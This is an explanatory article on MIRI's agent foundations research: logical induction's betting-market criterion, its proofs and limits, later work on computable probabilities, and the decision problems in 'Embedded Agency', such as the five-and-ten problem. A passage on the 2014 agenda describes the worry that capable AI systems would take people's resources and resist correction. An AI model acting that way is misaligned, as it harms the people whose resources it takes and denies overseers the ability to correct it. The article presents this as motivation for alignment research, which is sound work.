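# Logical Induction and Embedded Agency as Research Results of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

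## The problem: reasoning about mathematics and about oneself

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2018 Abram Demski and Garrabrant published "Embedded Agency", a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Both works are part of agent foundations, MIRI's research on the basic theory of reasoning and decision-making, which the institute hoped would help people to align AI, meaning to build AI systems that reliably pursue goals in keeping with human interests.

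### Uncertainty about a digit of π

Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, and no existing computer could find it in a reasonable time. Most people would put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. The mathematical writer Qiaochu Yuan uses this example in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), an introduction to the subject, and points out that this estimate is odd. In 2016 mathematicians had no proof that the digits of π are evenly spread, and the digit is not random, because the definition of π determines it.

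Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program an observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because someone chose the input by tossing a coin out of sight. This uncertainty is empirical, and the observer can settle it only by looking. If the observer knows the input too but hasn't had time to work through the program's steps, the remaining uncertainty about the output is logical and can be reduced by thinking alone.

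Logical uncertainty is common. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives the example of a programmer choosing between two sorting methods for a particular dataset. Running both would show which is faster, but would defeat the purpose of choosing. Mathematicians make similar guesses. Yuan notes that a reasonable first estimate of the chance that a large number N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number of about a hundred digits.

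Standard probability theory rules out all of these estimates. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Logicians count "A implies B" as false only when A is true and B is false. So if the digit of π is in fact a 7, "1+1=2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a perfect Bayesian, a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability exactly, must be at least as sure of the digit as that 1+1=2. If the digit is something else, the same argument applies to the statement that it is not a 7, and the probability of a 7 must be zero. A probability of one in ten violates the law in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to every statement that a finite computation can settle.

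This assumption, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* that almost all formal theories of intelligence suffer from it. A reasoner is "coherent" if its probabilities obey the laws of probability. A coherent reasoner can still be unsure of statements that the axioms of mathematics leave undecided, but it can't be unsure of the digits of π, because the axioms determine them.

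In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), a reply to experts whom a grant-maker had asked to assess MIRI's papers, Soares considers a simple workaround, which is to leave the variables labelled "φ" and "not φ" unconnected in the probability distribution. Nothing then forces the probability of either to 0 or 1, but the labels no longer mean anything, so the distribution is useless for reasoning about φ. Some of the logical structure has to stay. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed enforcing P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B, but this leaves open the original question of what the probabilities should be before the reasoner finds the proof.

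### The bookmaker who knows more

The usual defence of the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to works by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, published in 1931 and 1937. In this argument, a probability is a price for a bet. Someone who gives a statement a probability of 60% should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Suppose a person gives 60% to both "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even". A bookmaker can sell this person both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so the person loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. According to the argument, beliefs that permit a Dutch book are irrational, and only coherent probabilities rule one out.

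The argument demands too much of a reasoner with limited time. Suppose the reasoner gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%, which seems sensible, but the bookmaker has computed the digit and found a 7. The bookmaker buys the ticket on 7 from the reasoner for ten cents and collects a dollar. This too is a guaranteed loss for the reasoner, since the digit could not have been anything else. To be safe from every bookmaker, a reasoner must know every logical fact that any bookmaker might know. The philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, called for a weaker standard. Logical induction supplies one by requiring protection only against betting strategies that a computer can work out efficiently.

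### Ideal predictors that stand outside the world

MIRI's researchers took as their model of a good theory of reasoning an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. The predictor sees a string one bit at a time and guesses the next bit. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing the string. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler hypotheses count for more. The predictor discards programs whose output conflicts with the string and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest. Solomonoff induction gives every computable sequence some probability from the start, and it predicts as well as any computable method, up to a constant amount of error. No computer can carry it out, because no general procedure can tell which programs will keep producing output and which will run forever without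 producing any more.

The method deals with empirical uncertainty. One could try to apply it to mathematics by feeding it a string in which each bit records whether some sentence is true. Soares explains that this fails for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, because there are infinitely many of these axioms and the method gives probability zero to their all being true together. It therefore cannot take them as given and reason from them.

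Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action in 2000. On each turn, Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, receives an input that includes a reward and produces an output that affects its environment. It considers every computable environment, weighted by simplicity, works out what reward each course of action would bring in each, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

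AIXI and its environment are two separate machines connected by a channel, but a real agent is part of its environment and runs on hardware that other parts of the environment can alter. AIXI cannot represent this arrangement because it considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains AIXI is not one of them, since AIXI itself is not computable. Replacing AIXI with a computable agent does not solve the problem. To predict its world by simulating it in full, the agent would have to simulate everything in that world, including its own simulation, on a computer that is only a small part of that world.

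An agent in this position cannot compute all the consequences of what it knows about its surroundings or its own program, so it has to guess at some of them. For this reason, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) calls reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner "inherently a problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty". An agent simulating itself faces essentially the same difficulty as in the example of the digit of π.

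### What the 2014 agenda asked for

Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote *Agent Foundations* as MIRI's technical research agenda. It starts from a concern about AI systems that reason better than people do. More resources help with almost any goal, so by default such a system would have an incentive to take resources that people are using, and to resist attempts to correct it. An aligned system must therefore reliably pursue the goals its makers give it, those goals must be good ones, and it must cooperate when the makers find mistakes in its design.

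Most of the agenda is about reliability, which it presents as the area with the most questions ready for immediate work. It asks for a theory of how an agent should model a world that contains it and of what makes one available action better than another. It also asks how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. On logical uncertainty, it asks how a limited reasoner could approximate coherent probabilities and what probabilities the reasoner should start from. Hutter and others had defined an attractive starting point in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski proved that year that no computer could approximate it.

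Soares and Fallenstein began with theory, decades before they supposed anyone could build the systems in question, partly because they thought passing tests was not enough for a very capable system. Its designers, they argue, also need to understand exactly what problem it solves and why it can be expected to solve it. Their example is an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search arrived at a circuit that used tracks on the motherboard as a radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation that left out radio waves would not have led to this solution.

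The other reason is an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a calculating machine proceeds by necessary steps and no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the whole tree, but until programmers had the idea of it, they could hardly explain why any practical shortcut should work. MIRI wanted to describe an ideal solution for reasoning in general, as Shannon had for chess.

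The oscillator is good evidence that tests can miss what a search process will find, but it is little evidence about which theory is missing. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software, so an agent that does this badly will be unreliable nearly everywhere. That is plausible, but people reason under logical uncertainty all the time without a theory of it, and a machine might learn to do the same. Soares and Fallenstein accept that practice has often come before theory, that heuristics nobody understands might be enough to produce very capable systems, and that their own results might help people build capable systems as well as aligned ones. But they claim that poorly understood systems are unlikely to be aligned.

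Soares later clarified that advanced AI will almost certainly not run on formal logic. MIRI worked with logical sentences because mathematicians already had good tools for using them to make claims about programs. MIRI and its critics disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to align a system more intelligent than people without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrives first.

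### Two partial results

By April 2016 MIRI had split the problem of logical uncertainty in two and had an answer to each half. The first half is to respect logical relations between statements before being able to prove them. For example, the probabilities a reasoner assigns to the ten possible values of a distant digit of π must add up to 1. The second half is to notice how often statements of a given kind turn out true, which tells the reasoner to give each of those values a probability of about a tenth.

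*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) dealt with the first. Earlier work had required only that a reasoner's probabilities become coherent in the limit of infinite time. An algorithm can meet that standard while giving a statement any probability until it finds a proof, which doesn't help someone who needs an estimate sooner. Inductive coherence is a stricter standard that concerns lists of sentences a computer can write out quickly, with the nth sentence appearing in time polynomial in n. Suppose there are three such lists and, for every n, it is provable that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. Then the probabilities that the algorithm gives those three sentences at its nth stage must approach a total of 1 as n grows. Two smaller conditions require the probability of a contradiction to go to 0, and the probabilities to converge along any list in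 which each sentence provably implies the next.

Suppose the first list consists of theorems and every entry in the other two is a plain contradiction. Then only the theorem in each trio is true. The probabilities of the contradictions go to 0, so those of the theorems must go to 1. This holds even if the theorems' shortest proofs grow in length so fast that the algorithm falls further and further behind in finding them.

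The paper includes an algorithm that meets the definition. It runs random programs and reads the output of each as a list of assertions. It accepts the whole list if a search through proofs up to a certain length finds no conflict with the axioms or with assertions already accepted, and otherwise rejects it. The probability of a sentence is the chance that this procedure accepts it. For a digit of π, the probabilities of the ten possible values add up to 1 in the long run, but the method guarantees nothing about how the total is divided among them. The paper uses the 10¹⁰⁰th digit to illustrate this missing guarantee.

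Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) addressed the second half in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They started from a standard machine learning set-up in which a learner consults a panel of forecasters and follows those with the best records, and added growing delays in feedback. For example, a learner that predicts the 10th digit of π, then the 100th, then the 1,000th, waits longer each time to find out whether it was right.

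Long delays let bad forecasters look good. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an environment that tosses a fair coin and uses the result once, tosses another and uses the result ten times, then a third for a hundred times, and so on. Forecasters must make all their predictions about a coin before they see how it landed. The best possible forecaster says 50% every time and, with squared error as the penalty, loses a quarter of a point per prediction. A "gambler" who is always certain of heads loses either nothing or a full point per prediction. After four coins and 1,111 predictions, the best forecaster has lost about 278 points. The gambler has lost at most 111 if the fourth coin landed heads and at least 1,000 if it landed tails. The predictions about each new coin outnumber all the earlier ones combined, so the ranking keeps changing and a learner that goes by total score never settles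 on one forecaster. Giving later predictions less weight works for this environment, but fails in another where the repetitions grow faster.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, ignores most of the record so that the gamblers don't mislead it. It compares two forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions where they disagree, each made after the result of the previous one was known. It then copies the forecaster that does best in its worst such comparison. If some forecaster on the panel makes the best possible predictions on a given subsequence of questions, EvOp's predictions there converge to the same values.

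MIRI's presentation of this as an algorithm with the second ability goes somewhat beyond the theorem. The proof covers outcomes that arise at random, which the digits of π do not. Extending the result to them would require a definition of when a fixed sequence looks random to a forecaster with limited computing power, and the paper lacks a satisfactory one. EvOp also needs an optimal forecaster on its panel, and the paper describes its own bounds on convergence time as extremely weak.

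Neither method helped with the other's problem. The coherent algorithm filters programs for contradictions but doesn't score them on how often their assertions are true. A program that says every far digit is a 3 can pass the filter as long as the search for proofs finds no contradiction. EvOp does score forecasters, but on one subsequence of questions at a time. It may follow one forecaster on "the digit is a 7" and another on "the digit is not a 7", and nothing in the algorithm makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* traces the two methods to separate origins. The coherent algorithm was a modification of Demski's earlier scheme for assigning probabilities to sentences, while the work on frequencies had moved towards "sleeping experts", forecasters who may decline to answer.

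No theorem ruled out combining the two, but MIRI had found that the simplest way of doing each job interfered with the other. In April it asked whether a single algorithm could do both. Logical induction came out of Garrabrant's attempts to find one, as MIRI's *New paper* reported when the institute released the result that September.

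## What was proved: the logical induction theorem

Logical induction handles both halves of the problem with the single requirement that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from a reasoner's probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this requirement, and that any program that does has most of the properties earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic.

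### Prices, theorems and traders

The set-up is an imaginary stock market in which prices stand for probabilities, as in the Dutch book argument. Every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price.

Theorems come from a deductive process, a program that adds a finite number of proved sentences to a list each day. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to give sentences sensible probabilities well before the process proves or disproves them.

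Most sentences are unsettled on any given day, so the paper uses "worlds" to value shares in them. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It counts on day n if all the theorems listed so far are true in it and its assignments fit the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", so that exactly one of φ and "not φ" is true. Such a world may still contain a contradiction that only a long proof would expose. It stops counting once the list includes the theorems that expose the contradiction.

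A trader is a program that each day produces a formula for the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. The program must write its formula for day n in time polynomial in n, and the number of shares must vary continuously with the prices.

The second condition handles sentences that refer to their own prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", which logicians know how to construct in arithmetic. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and its share is worth $1. Otherwise, χ is false and the share is worthless. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise would profit at every price. A trader whose orders must vary continuously with the price can't jump from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither.

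### The criterion

A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, including cash, has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all the worlds that count on each day. In symbols, let Tᵢ be the trade on day i, Dₙ the list of theorems on day n, and W(…) the value of a set of holdings in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }

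is bounded below but not above. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not φ" costs 45 cents. One share of each costs 85 cents together and pays $1 in every world, a profit of 15 cents. A trader that can buy both every day gains 15n cents after n days in every world, with no risk of loss. This trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't offer these prices forever. It can offer them on a finite number of days, because the trader's total profit is then bounded. For any fixed margin, however small, the sum of the two prices can differ from $1 by more than that margin on only finitely many days.

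The trader in this example doesn't need to know what φ means, and φ never has to be proved or disproved. Suppose the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", but neither φ nor ψ is provable. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, and together they are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with what the process has listed. The trader has made at least $5, even though neither kind of share will ever pay out.

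The lower limit excludes traders that succeed only by taking ever larger risks. A trader might buy ten shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with a hundred shares, then a thousand. It makes money on every batch, but the amount it could lose while holding a batch grows without limit.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm in the paper has three parts. The first, the market maker, sets prices against a single trader, whose order formula it is given. The proof that suitable prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and keeps every price between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, the rule does too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged.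 At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it can't gain in any world. These prices may be irrational, so the market maker searches through sets of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gain therefore stays below $1.

There are infinitely many traders, so the second part, the trading firm, combines them into one. It lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that exceeds its limit. The kth trader on the list starts trading on day k.

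The third part, the budgeter, stops any one trader from ruining the firm. For each whole number b, it produces a version of the trader that can lose at most b dollars by scaling down orders that would risk more. The firm multiplies this version's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds up the results, so the traders' combined losses can't exceed $2.

Each day the market maker sets prices against the firm's combined order. If some polynomial-time trader exploited these prices, its possible losses would have a limit, so one of its budgets would be large enough to leave its orders unchanged. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of this trader's unlimited profits and lose at most $2 on all the others, so the firm would exploit the market as well. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gain below $1, so no such trader can exist, and the prices are a logical inductor. The argument works for every deductive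 process.

### Digits, paradoxes and future beliefs

Most of the proofs of the algorithm's other properties assume that the prices lack the property and then describe a trader that could profit from this.

To deal with the digits of π, "Logical Induction" first defines what it means for a fixed sequence to look random. A list of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, in the long run, a proportion p of the sentences is true, both in the whole list and in every part of it that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that uses the market's prices. Suppose the sentences "this digit of π is a 7", for a series of digits whose positions grow extremely fast, are pseudorandom with frequency one in ten. If the nth sentence costs 9 cents or less on day n for infinitely many n, a trader can buy shares on those days, holding at most one unsettled share at a time to limit its risk. About a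 tenth of the shares pay $1, so each brings in 10 cents on average and costs at most 9, and the trader's total profit has no upper limit. A similar trader sells if the price is too high, so the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 10 cents.

The result assumes that the digits are hard to predict. Each price eventually moves to $0 or $1, when the deductive process settles the digit. Until then, the prices of the ten possible values approach a total of $1, by the same kind of argument as for φ and "not φ". One algorithm therefore does both jobs that MIRI had separated in April 2016. A stronger version of the theorem also covers long delays of the kind that made the "gamblers" look good. If the parities of distant digits replace the coin tosses in that example, the price of each sentence still approaches 50 cents.

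The paradoxical sentence χ has a stable price too. Its version for day n reads "my price on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were noticeably below 80 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a true sentence for less than 80 cents each time. If it were noticeably above infinitely often, a trader could sell a false one for more than 80 cents each time. The price therefore approaches 80 cents. On any particular day it may be slightly above or below, which determines whether that day's sentence is true, but no efficient trader can predict which often enough to profit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person asked for the probability of "at ten tomorrow you will give this claim less than 80%" while a friend reads the person's beliefs with a precise brain scanner.

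The last of these properties is, roughly, that a logical inductor's present probability for φ, given that its future probability for φ will be above 95%, should be at least about 95%. Let L be the sentence "the price of φ will be above 95 cents on a certain later day". Suppose L costs 20 cents today and "φ and L" costs 15 cents, which implies a probability of only 75% for φ if L is true. A trader buys one share of "φ and L" and sells 0.95 of a share of L for 19 cents, which leaves it 4 cents ahead. If L is false, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader keeps the 4 cents. If L is true, the trader owes 95 cents, but it can sell a share of φ on the later day for more than that and use its share of "φ and L" to cover the sale. A trader could exploit prices that kept allowing such trades.

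The theorem has to replace "above 95 cents" with a slightly blurred threshold. Otherwise it would fail for a sentence such as "my price on that later day will be below 50 cents", which is certainly false if the price is 50 cents or more. A logical inductor gives the right answer there, so in such cases it does not defer to its future prices. The theorem is also narrower than the problem in the 2014 agenda, which was how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor that might work quite differently. The theorem only relates one algorithm's earlier probabilities to its later ones.

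### Other properties

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and safety from efficient exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version without the proofs, presents these twelve as the main case for the criterion. This case is fairly strong because ten separate properties follow from a single requirement that does not explicitly include any of them.

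Perhaps the most useful property is that prices can become accurate before the sentences are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and there is no general proof that it never outputs anything else. For each n, the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but may take very long to verify. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches $1. As with inductive coherence, the same holds for any list of theorems that a program can write out quickly. Prices also come to reflect more complicated relations between sentences. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices approach a total of $3 even while nobody can tell which three are true.

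The price of each sentence settles to a limit, because otherwise a trader could profit from the endless swings by buying low and selling high. These limits obey the laws of probability. Theorems end up at $1, refutable sentences at $0, and sentences that the axioms leave undecided strictly in between. One example of an undecided sentence is the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which by Gödel's theorem the axioms can't prove if they are consistent. A logical inductor's probability for this sentence converges to less than 1, but the inductor eventually assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than any given computable length.

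The limiting prices can also be used to predict observations at least as well as Solomonoff induction, up to a constant factor. They improve on it for mathematics because they give positive probability to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic being true together.

### The limits of the theorem

All of these guarantees concern the long run. If someone changed all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, or changed its prices on any finite number of days, it would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore places no restriction on any single day's prices. It implies that prices for a series of distant digits approach 10 cents, but it doesn't guarantee that the price for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit will be sensible on the day someone needs it.

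No program can calculate in general how long a theorem's price takes to get close to $1. Suppose a program could name, for any theorem and any margin, such as one cent, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a day past the one named for it on which the price is still too low. If the sentence is provable, the first search finds a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough margin. But no program can decide provability in Peano arithmetic, so no program can name the days. This holds for every logical inductor.

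The algorithm in the paper is also extremely slow. The market maker finds its prices by brute force, and for each candidate it checks every way of marking the relevant sentences true or false. If the firm lists traders from the shortest program to the longest, one with a 300-bit program may not start until around day 2³⁰⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which is also impractical but resembles many practical methods that reward the better predictors in a group.

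The algorithm lacks two more of the seventeen properties because it only forms beliefs. It doesn't choose which questions to spend computing time on, and it doesn't make decisions. The 2017 version adds that the way the algorithm revises its probabilities is "not very transparent". It sets each day's prices through a search against a huge mixture of traders, which gives little idea of how a particular piece of evidence should change a particular belief.

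### Later work on computable probabilities

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose an alternative market for claims that no finite amount of checking could confirm or refute, such as the claim that for every number n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. They object that logical induction takes a formal theory as given without explaining why anyone should believe it, and that it ignores the link between "x has property P" and "some number has property P".

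In their market, the holder of a share in "some number has P" can choose a finite list of numbers and exchange the share for one in "at least one number on this list has P". The holder of a share in "every number has P" must exchange it for a share in "every number on this list has P", where the opponent chooses the list. For the claim about primes, the opponent names some values of n, the holder answers with a list of candidates, and a computer checks whether they include a suitable pair above each n. The price is what traders would pay to play this game, which is not quite the probability that the claim is true. Some such compromise is unavoidable, because Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that once the market covers claims with four or more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", no computable rule can give each share a value that approaches $1 if the claim is true and $0 if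 it is false.

The objection about "some number has P" is only partly right. Peano arithmetic proves that if 3 has P then some number does, so a logical inductor's limiting price for "some number has P" is at least as high as for "3 has P". But that price may be too high. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price of "this is a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic" goes to zero for each proof, while the price of "there is a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic" does not, because the axioms can't refute it.

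A rule that Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964 would remove this gap. It requires the probability of "some number has P" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has P. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that if probabilities over Peano arithmetic are coherent and obey Gaifman's rule, they must be 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every false one. A theorem of Alfred Tarski implies that no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment. But a formula can always define the limit of a computable sequence of prices, so no logical inductor can obey the rule, even in the limit.

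Mercier and colleagues then drop Gaifman's rule and require only coherence, meaning that theorems have probability 1 and the probabilities of provably incompatible sentences add up. They prove that even these probabilities can't be computable. If they were, a program could go through every sentence of arithmetic in order and add either it or its negation to a list, keeping the probability of the whole list above zero. One of the two choices always works. The finished list would decide every sentence without contradicting the axioms, but by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can produce such a list.

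This doesn't conflict with the existence of a computable logical inductor, which the 2026 paper does not discuss. On any given day, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero. Infinitely many theorems therefore have a price of zero, so that day's prices are far from coherent and the impossibility result does not apply to them. It does apply to the limiting prices, which are coherent and so can't be computable. They are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce estimates that approach the right value without ever showing how close they are. A simpler example is a program that guesses whether another program will ever stop. It answers "no" until the other program stops, and "yes" from then on. Its guesses are eventually right, but there is no general way to tell whether a "no" is final.

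Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities useless in practice for this reason. The criticism applies to a logical inductor's limiting prices but is less damaging to the theory as a whole, because many of its theorems are about the daily prices. For example, if a list of theorems is easy to write out, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, perhaps long before a proof is available. Approaching the right limit for each sentence would not alone ensure this. There is still no useful bound on how long the daily prices take to converge. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logical relations over time instead of knowing them all from the start. They say they are unsure how to define one, but the logical induction criterion provides a definition.

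## What was argued: the four problems of embedded agents

A logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't act on them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask what else researchers would need to understand about an agent that is part of its world. They call the work an informal survey of obstacles. It contains examples, short derivations and open questions, but no central theorem. According to MIRI's project page, *Embedded Agency* was first released in 2018, the paper version followed in early 2019, and a substantial revision came out in August 2020.

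The survey opens with two characters, one of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. For him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, so he can look for the presses that give the best result. AIXI is in the same position.

Emmy, the example agent in "Embedded Agency", lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no screen or controller separating her from it, her mind is smaller than the world, she can alter herself, and she is made of the same material as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant identify four resulting problems, which are how she can choose, how she can model the world, how she can trust a more capable successor, and how she can keep her own parts from working against her. The problems overlap. For example, Emmy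 can improve herself only because she is made of parts.

### Five dollars or ten

Decision theory usually treats choosing as finding the input that maximizes a function. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is itself part of the world. If she can read her own program, she may be able to work out what she will choose. She then has to ask what would happen if she did something she can prove she won't do.

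The main example is a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the program takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, the program takes the 5, even though this rule looks safe.

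The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect a system of axioms to be able to prove, for any statement, that if the statement has a proof then it is true. Löb showed that a system can do this only for statements that it can prove anyway. If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable":

□(□P → P) → □P

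Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets $5, and if it takes the 10 it gets $0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, compares 5 with 0, and takes the 5. P is then true, because the world pays $5 for the first half, and the second half counts as true when the agent doesn't take the 10. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms can prove this too, since the argument only traces what two short programs do. By Löb's theorem P is therefore provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

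A real search has to stop somewhere, so a careful version of the argument needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch, who also worked on logical induction, has proved one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate. When the program meets a copy of itself, the same circular reasoning that costs the first agent five dollars leads both copies to cooperate. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so for large enough k the proof exists and both copies find it.

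The agent that takes the 5 goes wrong by treating an "if" statement as a guide to what its actions would cause. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. The agent has made no error in logic, since P is true. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the 10 and so never finds out what it is worth.

The obvious fixes only partly work. An agent that tries short proofs first takes the 10 in this world because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the world's program in an equivalent but more complicated form, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, and the agent finds the spurious one first. Making the agent uncertain about its hardware doesn't reliably help either. An agent that always turns left may believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.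 It then expects a right turn to come with the other effects of that damage, so it turns left.

A third repair is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. According to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020), the revision expanded this point from a few sentences to a full section. The section's example is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. The applicant might gain from a single random theft, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but wouldn't be hired if its program made a habit of stealing. Random trials therefore mislead the agent about whether stealing is a good policy.

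People easily take the $10 over the $5, and Demski and Garrabrant use the example to argue that there is no good formal account of how people do it. They don't expect real AI systems to take the $5. The derivation is sound, but it shows a flaw in only one agent design, which is weak evidence of a general gap in theory. The failure of three repairs is stronger evidence, though it doesn't rule out a repair that works.

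### What logical induction adds to decisions

A perfect Bayesian that knows its own program knows at once which action it will take. The probability of a payoff given some other action is then P(payoff and action) / P(action), which is 0/0. A logical inductor avoids this because it can be unsure what its own program will output. It can give each action a positive probability and compare the expected payoffs.

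*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that this is still not enough, using another version of the five-and-ten problem. The agent takes the 5 if its logical inductor expects a higher payoff given the 5 than given the 10, and otherwise takes the 10. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads the agent to settle on the 5. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and makes conditional bets, which lapse if their condition is false. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the 5, which is correct, and almost nothing if it takes the 10, which is false. The agent takes the 5, so the false bet lapses, and the trader loses nothing and can repeat both bets the next day. Better-informed traders can't take its money, because their bets on the 10 lapse as well.

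Some logical inductors behave this way, but the result doesn't establish that all do. In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat noted that this particular case can be fixed by making the inductor respect simple logical relations and give probability 1 to whatever has been proved. Eisenstat regards the example as an illustration of harder cases, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and must generalize from experience.

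Random trials solve the simple case here too. If the agent must take any action whose probability falls below a small number ε, it ends up taking the 10 in all but a fraction ε of the rounds. But suppose the payoff is the number of dollars the agent takes plus 100 times the probability the inductor assigned to it taking the 5. An agent that nearly always takes the 5 then gets about 105, while one that nearly always takes the 10 gets little more than 10. Trials can't reveal this difference because the inductor can't predict when one will happen. In each round its probability is already fixed, so the 10 looks better by 5, and the agent settles on the 10.

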